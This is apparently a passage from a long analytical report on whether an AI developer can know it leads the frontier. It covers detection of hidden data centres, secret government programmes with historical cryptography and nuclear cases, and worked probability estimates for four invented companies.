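| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A large industrial cooling plant | High; hard to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Fairly high, unless the owner hides the site |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or a supermarket | Much lower |
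| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Negligible from outside |

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the sharp drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single study of satellite images. In that study, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Four cases are too few to establish where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research. The classifier's perfect record above 10 MW is also weak evidence that it would recognise a disguised site.

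Electricity records have a similar limit, because an investigator who had every utility's records would still have a long list of buildings to check. A 10 MW data centre draws a large, steady load, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list five ways to look for a data centre that a state is trying to hide, none of which needs the state's permission: satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers. They also suggest a way to evade each one. A state could build underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, put the data centre inside a power station, buy chips through shell companies, or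 keep the staff small. They expect infrared images to be particularly useful because heat is hard to mask, but conclude that no method is foolproof alone and that the methods work best in combination.

A hidden site might not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW, which is less than the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. The owner would still have to pay for the site, which would cost about $3.8 billion for 100 MW at Epoch's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Some of the people who approved or received that money would know about the site.

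In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They treat satellite images and open sources as supplements to stronger methods. To find undeclared sites, they rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies, but they say it is unclear how effective any of these would be. Whether a whistleblower comes forward, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Their other methods, which include security features in the chips and sensors attached to them, require a state's cooperation and still need substantial research.

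These proposals mostly assume an agreement between governments, backed by inspectors or intelligence services. A private developer has neither. It can buy satellite images and read permits, but it can't demand a foreign utility's records or interview a rival's engineers, so its chance of noticing a hidden site must be lower than a government's.

Searching for longer makes a site more likely to be found, but repeated searches would probably share the same blind spots. Suppose each quarter's search has a 20% chance of finding a particular site. If the searches were independent, the chance of finding it within two years would be 83%. If there is a 30% chance that the owner has hidden the site from every available method, the two-year figure falls to 58%, and further searching could never raise the chance above 70%.

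Longer observation is more clearly useful at a site that investigators already know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a facility's power draw can reveal AI training even when the operator tries to disguise it. The method checks power data in five-minute windows and allows false alarms in 1% of them. It still worked against most disguises, and the more effective ones slowed the training or made it less efficient. Even the best-disguised runs set off alarms at several times the 1% rate, so the evidence of training grows stronger as more windows are checked.

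If a disguised run triggered an alarm in 3% of windows, for instance, an observer would expect 86 alarms in ten days, compared with 29 at a facility that wasn't training anything. Chance would hardly ever produce that difference if the windows were independent. A test like this could reduce the biggest source of error in the estimate of Larch's training run, which is the share of its chips used for training. But it needs detailed power data, which a rival wouldn't normally have.

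### Whom the hardware can rule out

Nobody can rank the leading developers by their hardware, because they all have large and similar amounts of it. Epoch AI projected in June that the largest sites of Meta and OpenAI would each reach about a million H100-equivalents by November 2026, and that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July. A 10% difference in compute equals about a month of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples every year, and less if efficiency grows faster.

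Comparing single sites also understates Google's computing capacity, because Google spreads its chips across many sites. Its largest site in Epoch's table had about 310,000 H100-equivalents in mid-June, but the 14 Google sites then operating had about 1.8 million in total. How much of that Google could use for one training run depends on the connections between the sites.

The evidence is more useful against rivals with far less hardware. If the leader has R times a rival's compute, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the rival can match the leader only if its algorithms are ahead by at least:

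years = ln R ÷ ln g

The table gives the result in months. The last two rows compare a hidden site with Colossus 2 at its projected size.

| Rival | Leader's advantage in compute | 3-fold yearly growth | 6-fold | 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 4 times | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | 11 times | 26 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| Hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents | 110 times | 51 months | 31 months | 20 months |

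A project small enough to escape detection by satellite would need algorithms 20 months to more than four years ahead of the leader's to make up for its lack of chips. A small group working alone is very unlikely to get that far ahead. If it stole the leader's methods, its algorithms would only match the leader's, and it would still be behind because it had fewer chips.

The case against a larger hidden site is weaker. A secret project has no customers to serve, so it could use every chip for training. If the leader used only a quarter of its chips for training, its computing advantage over a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would shrink from 11 times to less than three. The secret project could then close the gap with algorithms 4 to 11 months ahead of the leader's.

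The same reasoning applies to known Chinese companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei has about 12%. A developer with only Zhangbei would need algorithms 9 to 23 months ahead to match one with all of Colossus 2. If Microsoft is right that DeepSeek's pretraining is much less efficient than its own, at least one leading Chinese company is behind on algorithms too. A Chinese lead is therefore unlikely but still possible, because a company could combine several sites or rent capacity abroad.

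The estimated limit on the size of a hidden project is only as reliable as the count of the world's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further tracing. If each matched an H100, together they would nearly equal Colossus 2, the largest known site. They probably belong to many small owners, and a single site of that size would be extremely hard to hide, but the count alone does not rule out a secret competitor with nearly that much hardware.

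## Secret government programmes

A private company could hardly pay for a hidden site as large as Colossus 2 without its investors noticing, but a government might be able to fund one secretly. A developer that claims to have the best model therefore has to consider whether a state could secretly have a better one, and whether the developer would ever find out.

### Secret leads in cryptography

Governments have secretly been ahead of open research before. The best-documented cases come from cryptography in the 1970s, when people working for or with the British and American governments made several discoveries before open researchers did.

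In the 1960s, armed forces struggled to deliver secret keys to everyone who had to send or read coded messages. Cryptographers assumed that sender and receiver had to share a secret in advance, since otherwise an eavesdropper would know as much as the receiver. James Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recounts how he came to doubt this while working for GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. He had read a wartime report from Bell Telephone in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. The receiver needs no shared secret because he does part of the scrambling himself. Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and within a few minutes he proved that it could in principle. He wrote up the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

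Ellis left the practical side to others because his number theory was weak, and GCHQ took almost four more years to find a workable method. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, proposed one based on prime numbers. The receiver picks two large primes, P and Q, and openly sends out their product, N. To encrypt a number M, the sender computes:

C = Mᴺ mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. If P is 5 and Q is 7, N is 35, and the message 3 becomes 3³⁵ mod 35 = 12. The receiver, who knows P and Q, can work out two other exponents, 5 and 3, and compute 12⁵ mod 7 and 12³ mod 5. Both equal 3, and the only number below 35 that fits both results is 3. An eavesdropper sees only 35 and 12, and would first have to factor 35. That is easy for 35, but nobody has publicly shown how to do it on an ordinary computer when the primes have many hundreds of digits.

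Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, which three MIT researchers published in 1977 and which later became a foundation of internet security. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. This method is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, after the Americans who published it.

The other case began around 1974, when an IBM team designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES). *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) revealed that the team already knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to break ciphers. An attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The same key acts on both messages, so it cancels out when the attacker compares the inputs to each scrambling step. Some differences then come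 out more often than chance would predict, and these patterns reveal parts of the key.

IBM built defences against the attack into DES. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, the company kept its reasons secret to avoid revealing the technique and weakening an American advantage over other countries. Coppersmith does not say when the NSA first learned of the attack.

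| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, the general idea | January 1970 (Ellis) | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Between January 1974 and August 1976 (Williamson) | November 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 3 months to 2 years 10 months |
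| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest (IBM) | 1990 (Murphy, then Biham and Shamir) | About 16 years |

Williamson's lead is a range because he wrote up the key exchange in August 1976, long after he thought of it.

The open researchers didn't know that GCHQ had made the discovery before them. GCHQ officially disclosed its work only in 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from its own files, but *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that experts believed the claim, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reported that Diffie accepted it too.

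Part of the evidence about DES was public from the 1970s on, because anyone could read the cipher's full specification, including the tables that defended it against the secret attack. Many people suspected that the designers were hiding something, but they guessed it was a deliberate weakness. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the cipher's structure made it much weaker. Just before their book went to press, Coppersmith told them that his team had known of the attack for 18 years. They asked whether it was the strongest attack the team knew of, and he refused to answer, so even after the disclosure outsiders couldn't tell how far ahead the insiders were.

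These cases show that a hidden lead of several years is possible, but not how common such leads are. Governments chose which discoveries to disclose, and a state that had fallen behind would have had nothing to announce. The secret researchers weren't ahead in everything. Ellis notes that nobody in the closed community anticipated the first published scheme based on the knapsack problem, a puzzle about picking numbers that add up to a given total, although such schemes turned out to be weak. GCHQ also had trouble using its discoveries. Its director at the time said in a speech, *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016), that the high cost of computer processing had held back early development.

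### What Flyorov read in the journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the existence of a secret programme from outside it. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being struck, according to the Nuclear Museum. In 1942 he was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that he got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from them. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

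Flyorov was right, but the Soviet state had better evidence than he did. Its spies reported British and American work on a fission weapon shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. According to an archivist's summary of a letter from Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, scientists and intelligence reports both prompted Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

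The silence on fission was informative because physicists had been publishing freely. If they normally published ten papers on it every three months, at random times, the chance of seeing none in three months would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so a reader could rule out coincidence. For a group that normally published one important paper every three months, the chance would be e⁻¹, or 37%. Frontier developers are now closer to the second case. Google DeepMind delays strategic papers, and its rivals describe little of their best work, so a gap in the literature no longer suggests that a government has intervened.

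Staff moves would be a better signal today. If several dozen well-known researchers left the leading companies within a few months and wouldn't say where they were going, their employers would notice long before anyone else. But a government could avoid detection this way by recruiting slowly, or by giving researchers classified work at their current companies.

Flyorov also couldn't tell from the silence how far the Americans had got. When he wrote to Stalin, they hadn't yet achieved a chain reaction, and they didn't test a bomb until July 1945. Someone who drew the same inference about AI would know that a programme existed, but not whether it was ahead.

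### Why an AI lead would be harder to keep secret

Ellis and Cocks needed little more than pen and paper. A state that wanted a better model than the companies' would need chips and electricity to train it, on a scale that satellites can probably detect. It would also need researchers. In 1970, professional cryptographers mostly worked for governments in closed communities, as Ellis describes, and academic work on codes expanded only later. But companies now employ most of the leading AI researchers and can pay them far more than a civil-service salary.

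A secret team with few chips could still get ahead if its methods were good enough. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a lead of 3.4 years, as long as Cocks's, is equivalent to having about 40 times (3^3.4) as much computing power. That would more than make up for the gap between a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and the largest known site.

A lead of that length is unlikely for two reasons. First, AI researchers find out what works mainly by running experiments, and Anthropic argues that more computing power leads to better algorithms because it allows more experiments. Anthropic is an interested party here too, but its argument matches how researchers describe their work. Second, methods spread quickly. DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months after OpenAI showed that one was possible. At the same rate, four months of algorithmic progress amounts to a factor of only 1.4.

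DeepSeek had a hint from OpenAI's release, though. Ellis points out that most scientists gain from being first to publish, while cryptographers gain by telling potential adversaries as little as possible. A government that uses a model for hacking or weapons design benefits without selling anything, so it has no commercial reason to release the model, and rivals may never get such a hint.

### What a state can do that a company can't

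A state can buy or steal a company's model and train it further on secret data, which needs much less hardware than training a frontier model from the beginning. The result would probably be no better in general than the company's best internal model, but it could be much better at a task such as breaking into foreign networks, where the state has data that no company has.

Governments can also force companies to cooperate. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

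A state with access to several companies' secrets could get ahead without discovering anything itself. Suppose four companies have each found a different secret method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. A government that combined all four would improve efficiency by a factor of 16, eight times as much as any one company. That lead equals 23 months of progress if efficiency triples every year, or 9 months if it grows 16-fold every year. The real advantage would be smaller, because rivals often find the same methods and some methods wouldn't combine well.

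A government can also hide the cost, up to a point. The United States publishes totals for its intelligence budget, about $100 billion a year, but few details. At Epoch's average cost, a 100 MW site built over two years would take about 2% of that budget each year. A one-gigawatt site, about as large as the largest known, would take 19%, and many more officials and members of Congress would have to know about it. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people and was kept secret from the American public until August 1945, although Soviet spies had found out about it.

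### Bostrom on finding and monitoring projects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether governments could find and monitor advanced AI projects. He thought that intelligence agencies weren't looking very hard at the time, presumably because hardly anyone expected superintelligence soon. If respected scientists came to believe it was near, he expected the agencies to start watching the relevant researchers, and governments to nationalise any project in their territory that seemed close to success. He thought governments might also try to steal or sabotage foreign projects.

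In Bostrom's account, the difficulty of monitoring depends on its purpose. To keep track of the leader, an agency might only need to watch the few projects with the most resources. To stop all such work, it would have to watch many small groups and individuals. Bostrom thought that most capable researchers would be easy to identify, because they publish papers, attend conferences and correspond with one another. A project kept secret from the start would be harder to find. It could pass as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading its code could tell the difference.

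Bostrom wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, which made it harder to monitor than a project that needs a lot of physical equipment. Frontier training now needs some of the largest industrial sites in the world, so by his own reasoning it has become easier to monitor. His point that a project can be disguised still applies, because a data centre that trains a secret model can look exactly like one that serves customers.

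Bostrom was writing about states that monitor other people's projects, and he takes for granted legal powers and spies that a company trying to monitor a state does not have.

### State projects on the public record

Published orders and contracts show that the American government uses AI companies' models for secret work. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, and said agencies were already using them. Only people in classified environments could get access, so for a time those agencies had models that Anthropic's competitors may not have known about. A month later, the Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

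The largest declared civilian project is the Genesis Mission. In an executive order of November 2025, Trump told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use them to train scientific models and AI agents. The department had announced in October that it would build Solstice, a supercomputer with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. That would be very roughly 230,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of Colossus 2 at its projected size. Several frontier developers have agreed to take part, so they can see some of the mission from inside. The same laboratories design nuclear weapons, and chips bought for science could also serve a classified project there, though no public evidence shows that this is happening.

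The public knows of other American plans only through announcements. In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. Choosing an intelligence chief would make sense whether the government wanted to oversee the companies, protect them from spies or build AI itself, so the appointment alone is not evidence that it is training a frontier model.

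The claim that the United States is secretly racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) is speculation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a commission advising Congress called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It also notes that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. Their absence is fair evidence that no government has taken over the whole field, but weaker evidence against a single classified project, which wouldn't require other developers to keep their work secret.

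In its 2017 national plan, China's government openly set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Anthropic reports that the People's Liberation Army is already buying commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. If so, the army probably has nothing much better of its own for those jobs, though a secret unit elsewhere in the state could have a model that it doesn't share with ordinary military users.

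China's shortage of chips is the main reason to doubt that it has a hidden lead. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If a secret Chinese project took all of Huawei's 2026 output and one American developer got a tenth of Nvidia's, the American developer would still have 2.5 times as much new computing power. The secret project would need algorithms 4 to 10 months ahead of the American developer's to make up the difference. Huawei's other customers would also notice that their deliveries had stopped.

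China has other sources of chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At Epoch's average cost for a complete site, that sum would pay for roughly 65,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also points to reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, and that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the United States bans from sale to China. These accounts concern companies rather than a secret state project, but they show that a count of Chinese-made chips would miss much of the hardware that Chinese developers use.

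Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. This is a good reason not to treat American warnings as evidence of a hidden programme, but it doesn't rule one out, because a government that hid its project would presumably hide its intentions too.

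### Who can see whom

Governments can learn much more about companies than companies can about governments. The British and American governments have institutes that test frontier models, sometimes before release. An agency that buys from several developers can run their best available models on the same secret tasks, which no developer can do with its rivals' internal models. Intelligence agencies can also spy on developers. In the invented case of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, a government with access to all four could fill in the whole table.

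A developer can't scrutinise a secret government programme the way a government can scrutinise the developer. It can't test a classified model unless the government invites it to, and it would break the law if it spied. Some of its employees may know whether a government programme is ahead, but secrecy rules limit whom they can tell. In the United States, employees with security clearances sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information. They may discuss it only with others who have clearance and need it for their work, and they can go to prison if they tell anyone else.

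Suppose an engineer at Birch spends half her week at a government laboratory, where she learns that a classified model scores 185 on the index, seven points more than Birch's best. She can't tell her chief executive, who continues to announce in good faith that Birch is first. She also can't correct the company's internal forecast or explain why she thinks it is wrong, so Birch can't act on what she knows.

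The history of the DES cipher shows that a government and one company can share a secret lead for years. A few people at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis for about 16 years before anyone published it, while competitors worked without it. The Japanese company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, which researchers broke in 1988 using some of the same ideas. NTT then designed a stronger version, which researchers broke with the full technique in 1990. A developer with no government contracts may therefore have more to worry about from a rival that has them than from a state working alone.

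Secrecy also keeps information from people inside the government. Harry Truman learned about the atomic bomb in any detail only after he became president in April 1945. Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that internal secrecy keeps a state's own analysts from knowing everything their side knows, or from judging classified claims reliably. If an official assured a company that no agency was ahead of it, the company couldn't check. The official might be mistaken, or might be lying because the government wanted the company to hurry or to relax.

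### When a search finds nothing

How much a company learns from finding no secret programme depends on the kind of programme it was looking for. In the table below, the company starts by giving each kind a 10% chance of existing. The chances that it would notice each kind are invented, but their order follows from the traces each kind would leave.

| Kind of programme | Main traces | Chance that the company would have noticed | Chance that it exists, after finding nothing |
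|---|---|---|---|
| A state trains its own frontier model from the beginning | A very large site, chip purchases, missing researchers | 80% | 2.2% |
| A state secretly improves a rival company's model | A contract, some cleared staff at the rival | 20% | 8.2% |
| A small state team has a better training method but hasn't yet used it at scale | Almost none | 5% | 9.5% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If p is the starting chance and d is the chance of noticing, the chance after an unsuccessful search is:

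p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Finding nothing cuts the chance in the top row by almost four-fifths but changes the chance in the bottom row by almost nothing, so a company that treated the two results alike would be far too confident. The bottom row matters less for a claim to have the best model today, because a method that nobody has used at scale hasn't produced a better model. It matters more for a claim about who will reach a threshold first, because the state could start a large training run at any time. The programme would then leave the traces in the top row, and the company would have until the end of the run, perhaps three months, to notice them.

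## A worked estimate of the chance of being first

A developer that finds no secret programme has some evidence about whether it is ahead, but it still has to combine that evidence with what it knows about its declared rivals. The example below does this for four imaginary companies, A, B, C and D. The inputs are invented, so the result only illustrates the method.

All the distances are in months of progress, where one month is how far the best released models advance in an average month. At the 14 index points a year that Epoch AI measured, a month is worth about 1.2 points, but converting points to months is risky. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models trail the best models by 3 months on average and equates this with about 7 points. At 14 points a year, 7 points would be 6 months. Epoch AI compares the 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but its table of frontier scores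 puts those models only 3 points apart, so the page on open-weight models and the page with the table probably use different versions of the scale. Mixing them could make a conversion wrong by a factor of two.

### The calculation

A's internal model is 3 months ahead of its released model, which leads the released models of B, C and D by 1, 2 and 4 months respectively. Gaps between real companies' released models can be about this size. Among models released by the end of July 2026, Anthropic's best score in Epoch AI's table was 0.7 months ahead of OpenAI's, 4.4 months ahead of Moonshot AI's and 6.7 months ahead of Google's.

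A's internal model is therefore 4 months ahead of B's released model (3 + 1), so B is ahead of A only if B's internal model is more than 4 months ahead of its released one. A company's internal lead is the gap between its best internal model and its best released model. A knows its own internal lead but must treat its rivals' as uncertain.

The exponential distribution is a simple way to describe that uncertainty. It makes short leads more common than long ones, sets no upper limit, and needs only one number, the mean m. The probability that a rival's internal lead is longer than x months is e^(−x/m).

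| Rival | A's public lead | Internal lead the rival would need | Chance that it is ahead if m = 3 | Chance that it is ahead if m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 month | More than 4 months | 26% | 51% |
| C | 2 months | More than 5 months | 19% | 43% |
| D | 4 months | More than 7 months | 10% | 31% |

To be first, A has to be ahead of all three, and no unknown programme can be ahead of A. If these events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

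P(A is first) = (1 − u) × (1 − e^(−(h + g₁)/m)) × (1 − e^(−(h + g₂)/m)) × (1 − e^(−(h + g₃)/m))

Here h is A's own internal lead, g₁ to g₃ are its public leads over the three rivals, and u is the chance that an unknown programme is ahead. With a mean of 3 months, A leads its known rivals with probability 0.74 × 0.81 × 0.90, or 54%. A is likely to be ahead of any one rival, but only slightly more likely than not to be ahead of all three. A 5% chance that an unknown programme is ahead lowers A's chance of being first to 51%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 43%.

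A developer that compared its internal model only with its rivals' products would wrongly put its chance of leading them at 100%, because the rivals may also have better models they haven't released. In early December Anthropic published the pretraining losses and internal capability scores of its models since 2023, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's chart, published two weeks earlier, also ends with an unreleased model from November. Both companies therefore had unreleased models better than their products at the same time. Each can now see roughly how much the other has gained, but only on the other's own scale.

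### Which inputs matter

The estimate depends most on the rivals' mean internal lead. If it is 6 months instead of 3, A's chance of leading its known rivals falls from 54% to 19%. The chance of an unknown programme being ahead would have to rise from zero to 65% to lower A's chance of being first as much.

A can estimate the mean from the dates of past releases, but it is easy to get wrong. If a company progresses at the usual pace and holds each model for a certain number of months, its internal lead will be about that many months. Suppose B has finished four models. It released two of them after 2 and 4 months, and the other two are still unreleased after 3 months each. The released models waited 3 months on average, but this ignores the waits that haven't ended. For an exponential distribution, the standard estimate divides all the waiting time so far by the number of releases:

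(2 + 4 + 3 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6 months

So A could estimate its chance at either 54% or 19% from the same release history, depending on whether it counted the unreleased models. Many of the real delays that outsiders have been able to put dates on have not ended yet either.

The mean also depends on the pace of progress. A company that holds its models for 3 months while improving at 1.9 times the usual rate has an internal lead equal to 5.7 months of progress at the usual rate.

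A's chance of being first also depends on how much rivals' internal leads vary. If every rival's internal lead were exactly 3 months, A would be certain to be ahead of them all, since even the closest rival needs a lead of more than 4 months to pass A. The exponential distribution has the same mean but allows for occasional very long leads, which account for all of A's risk from known rivals. With only a few dated releases per company, A can't tell how common such long leads are.

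A can't estimate u, the chance that an unknown programme is ahead, from data. Nobody has a list of secret AI programmes, and the historical cases are only those that governments chose to disclose. Evidence about chips and staff can narrow the range of reasonable estimates, but two careful people could still choose 2% and 20%.

The size of the final training run is no longer a strong reason to think a hidden programme is very unlikely to be first. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic recently said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as 机器之心 reports. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 30% of their theoretical speed, could perform that many in about 13 months with 16-bit numbers, or about half that time with less precise 8-bit numbers. A site of that size is near the limit of what satellites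 can reliably find. The chance remains low because the site's owner would still need methods as good as Anthropic's, and probably far more computing power for the experiments that produce such methods.

An outside evaluator could replace some of these guesses with observations. METR's earlier work with four developers' internal models shows that the necessary access is possible. If an evaluator confirmed that A was ahead of B and C, only D and the unknown programme would remain, and A's chance of being first would rise from 51% to 86% (0.90 × 0.95). Confirming only that A was ahead of B would raise it to 70%, and confirming only that A was ahead of C would raise it to 63%, so A gains most from checking its closest rival. Even if the evaluator confirmed that A was ahead of all three, A's chance could not rise above 95% unless A also learned something about unknown programmes.

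### When rivals' leads move together

The 54% assumes that B's internal lead is unrelated to C's or D's. In practice, when one company's lead is long, the others' are likely to be long too. A law that required months of testing before release would lengthen every company's internal lead. A new training method that spread as staff moved between companies could do the same if they all used it in their next models at about the same time.

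Positive correlation between the rivals' internal leads raises A's chance of being ahead of everyone. Out of 100 equally likely situations, B is ahead of A in 26, C in 19 and D in 10. If the leads are independent, these situations overlap only by chance, so at least one rival is ahead in 46 and A leads in 54. If all three rivals instead always have the same internal lead, then whenever it is longer than 7 months, D is ahead, and so are B and C. The situations in which C or D is ahead all fall within the 26 in which B is ahead, so A leads in the other 74.

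A's chance of leading is lowest in the opposite case, in which no two rivals are ever ahead of A at once. A is then behind some rival in 55 of the 100 situations and leads in 45. Something close to this could happen if rivals competed for the same scarce chips, so that one company's gain was another's loss. With a mean of 3 months, A's chance of leading its known rivals must therefore be between 45% and 74%, however the leads are related. This 29-percentage-point range is somewhat smaller than the 35-point fall from doubling the mean.

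Correlation makes it more likely that A is first, but it also means that if A is behind one rival, it is probably behind several. Evidence about one company is therefore evidence about the others. If A learned that B had an internal lead of 8 months, it should raise its estimates of the leads at C and D. A's own internal lead is also evidence about its rivals' leads, because whatever delays A's releases may be delaying everyone's.

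### Discounting a measured lead

So far the calculation has treated A's public leads of 1, 2 and 4 months as exact, but real scores have errors. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. If two models have independent errors of that size, the standard deviation of the gap between them is about 2.8 points, or 2.4 months. The true figure may be lower, because both models take many of the same tests. But the interval doesn't cover differences in elicitation or mistakes in converting points to months, so a standard deviation of 3 months is a reasonable assumption for the total error.

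A should also consider how far apart leading developers usually are. According to Mathur, Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A can therefore model its lead over a rival as a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 months. This favours neither company and puts them 2.4 months apart on average. The distribution is A's prior, its view before it sees the measurement.

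Suppose A then measures its lead over one rival as 2 months. The best estimate of the true lead combines the prior with the measurement, giving each a weight that depends on its precision:

expected lead = observed lead × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance) = 2 × 9 ÷ (9 + 9) = 1 month

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the prior and the measurement have the same variance, so A should estimate its lead at half of what it measured. A measured lead of 2 months could come from a true lead of 1 month that was overstated, or from a true lead of 3 months that was understated. Small true leads are more common than large ones, so an overstatement is more likely.

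The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(9 × 9 ÷ 18), or 2.1 months. This gives A a 68% chance of being ahead, which is the probability that a normal variable with mean 1 and standard deviation 2.1 is above zero. If A had taken the measurement at face value, it would have estimated 75%. To be 95% sure, it would need a measured lead of about 7 months, which is longer than the gaps Amodei describes between leading American companies.

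The right discount depends on the rival. Amodei estimated that American models were generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American developer that accepted this might centre its prior for a Chinese rival on a lead of 9 months instead of 0. The same measured lead of 2 months would then imply an expected lead of 5.5 months. However, Amodei has an interest in how people see this gap. A developer that relied too heavily on such a prior would also be slow to notice a Chinese company catching up.

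Applying the same discount to all three public leads in the worked example would halve them to 0.5, 1 and 2 months, and A's chance of leading its known rivals would fall from 54% to 41%. Allowing for the remaining uncertainty about each gap would lower that chance to about a third.

### How quickly a lead expires

Even an accurate estimate goes out of date. Suppose a rival is 2 months behind A and improves 1.9 times as fast. Each month A advances by one month of progress and the rival by 1.9, so the gap closes by 0.9. In general:

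time until the rival draws level = lead ÷ (rival's relative speed − 1)

For this rival the answer is 2 ÷ 0.9, or about 2.2 months. The speed of 1.9 is METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, and the other speeds in the table are the ends of the ranges METR considered plausible.

| Rival's speed relative to A's | Time until a 2-month lead is gone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 6.7 months |
| 1.5 | 4 months |
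| 1.9 | 2.2 months |
| 2.8 | 1.1 months |
| 3 | 1 month |

However, METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with a rival. If A has accelerated as much as its rival, the relative speed is 1 and the rival never catches up. A would need to know both its rival's position and pace to tell which row applies.

A developer's chance of being first can fall well before a rival is expected to overtake it. In the worked example, suppose B starts to improve 1.9 times as fast as A, while C and D improve at the same rate as A. The internal lead B needs to be ahead of A shrinks from 4 months to 3.1 after one month and 2.2 after two. A's chance of leading its known rivals falls from 54% to 47%, and then to 38%, even if no company releases anything in that time.

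A leader can also shrink its lead by waiting. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. If a developer were two months ahead and a delay pushed back all its later models by six weeks, its lead over an equally fast rival would fall to less than three weeks.

Measuring a lead also takes time. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, and a rival 2 months behind and improving 1.9 times as fast would catch up in less than 10 weeks.

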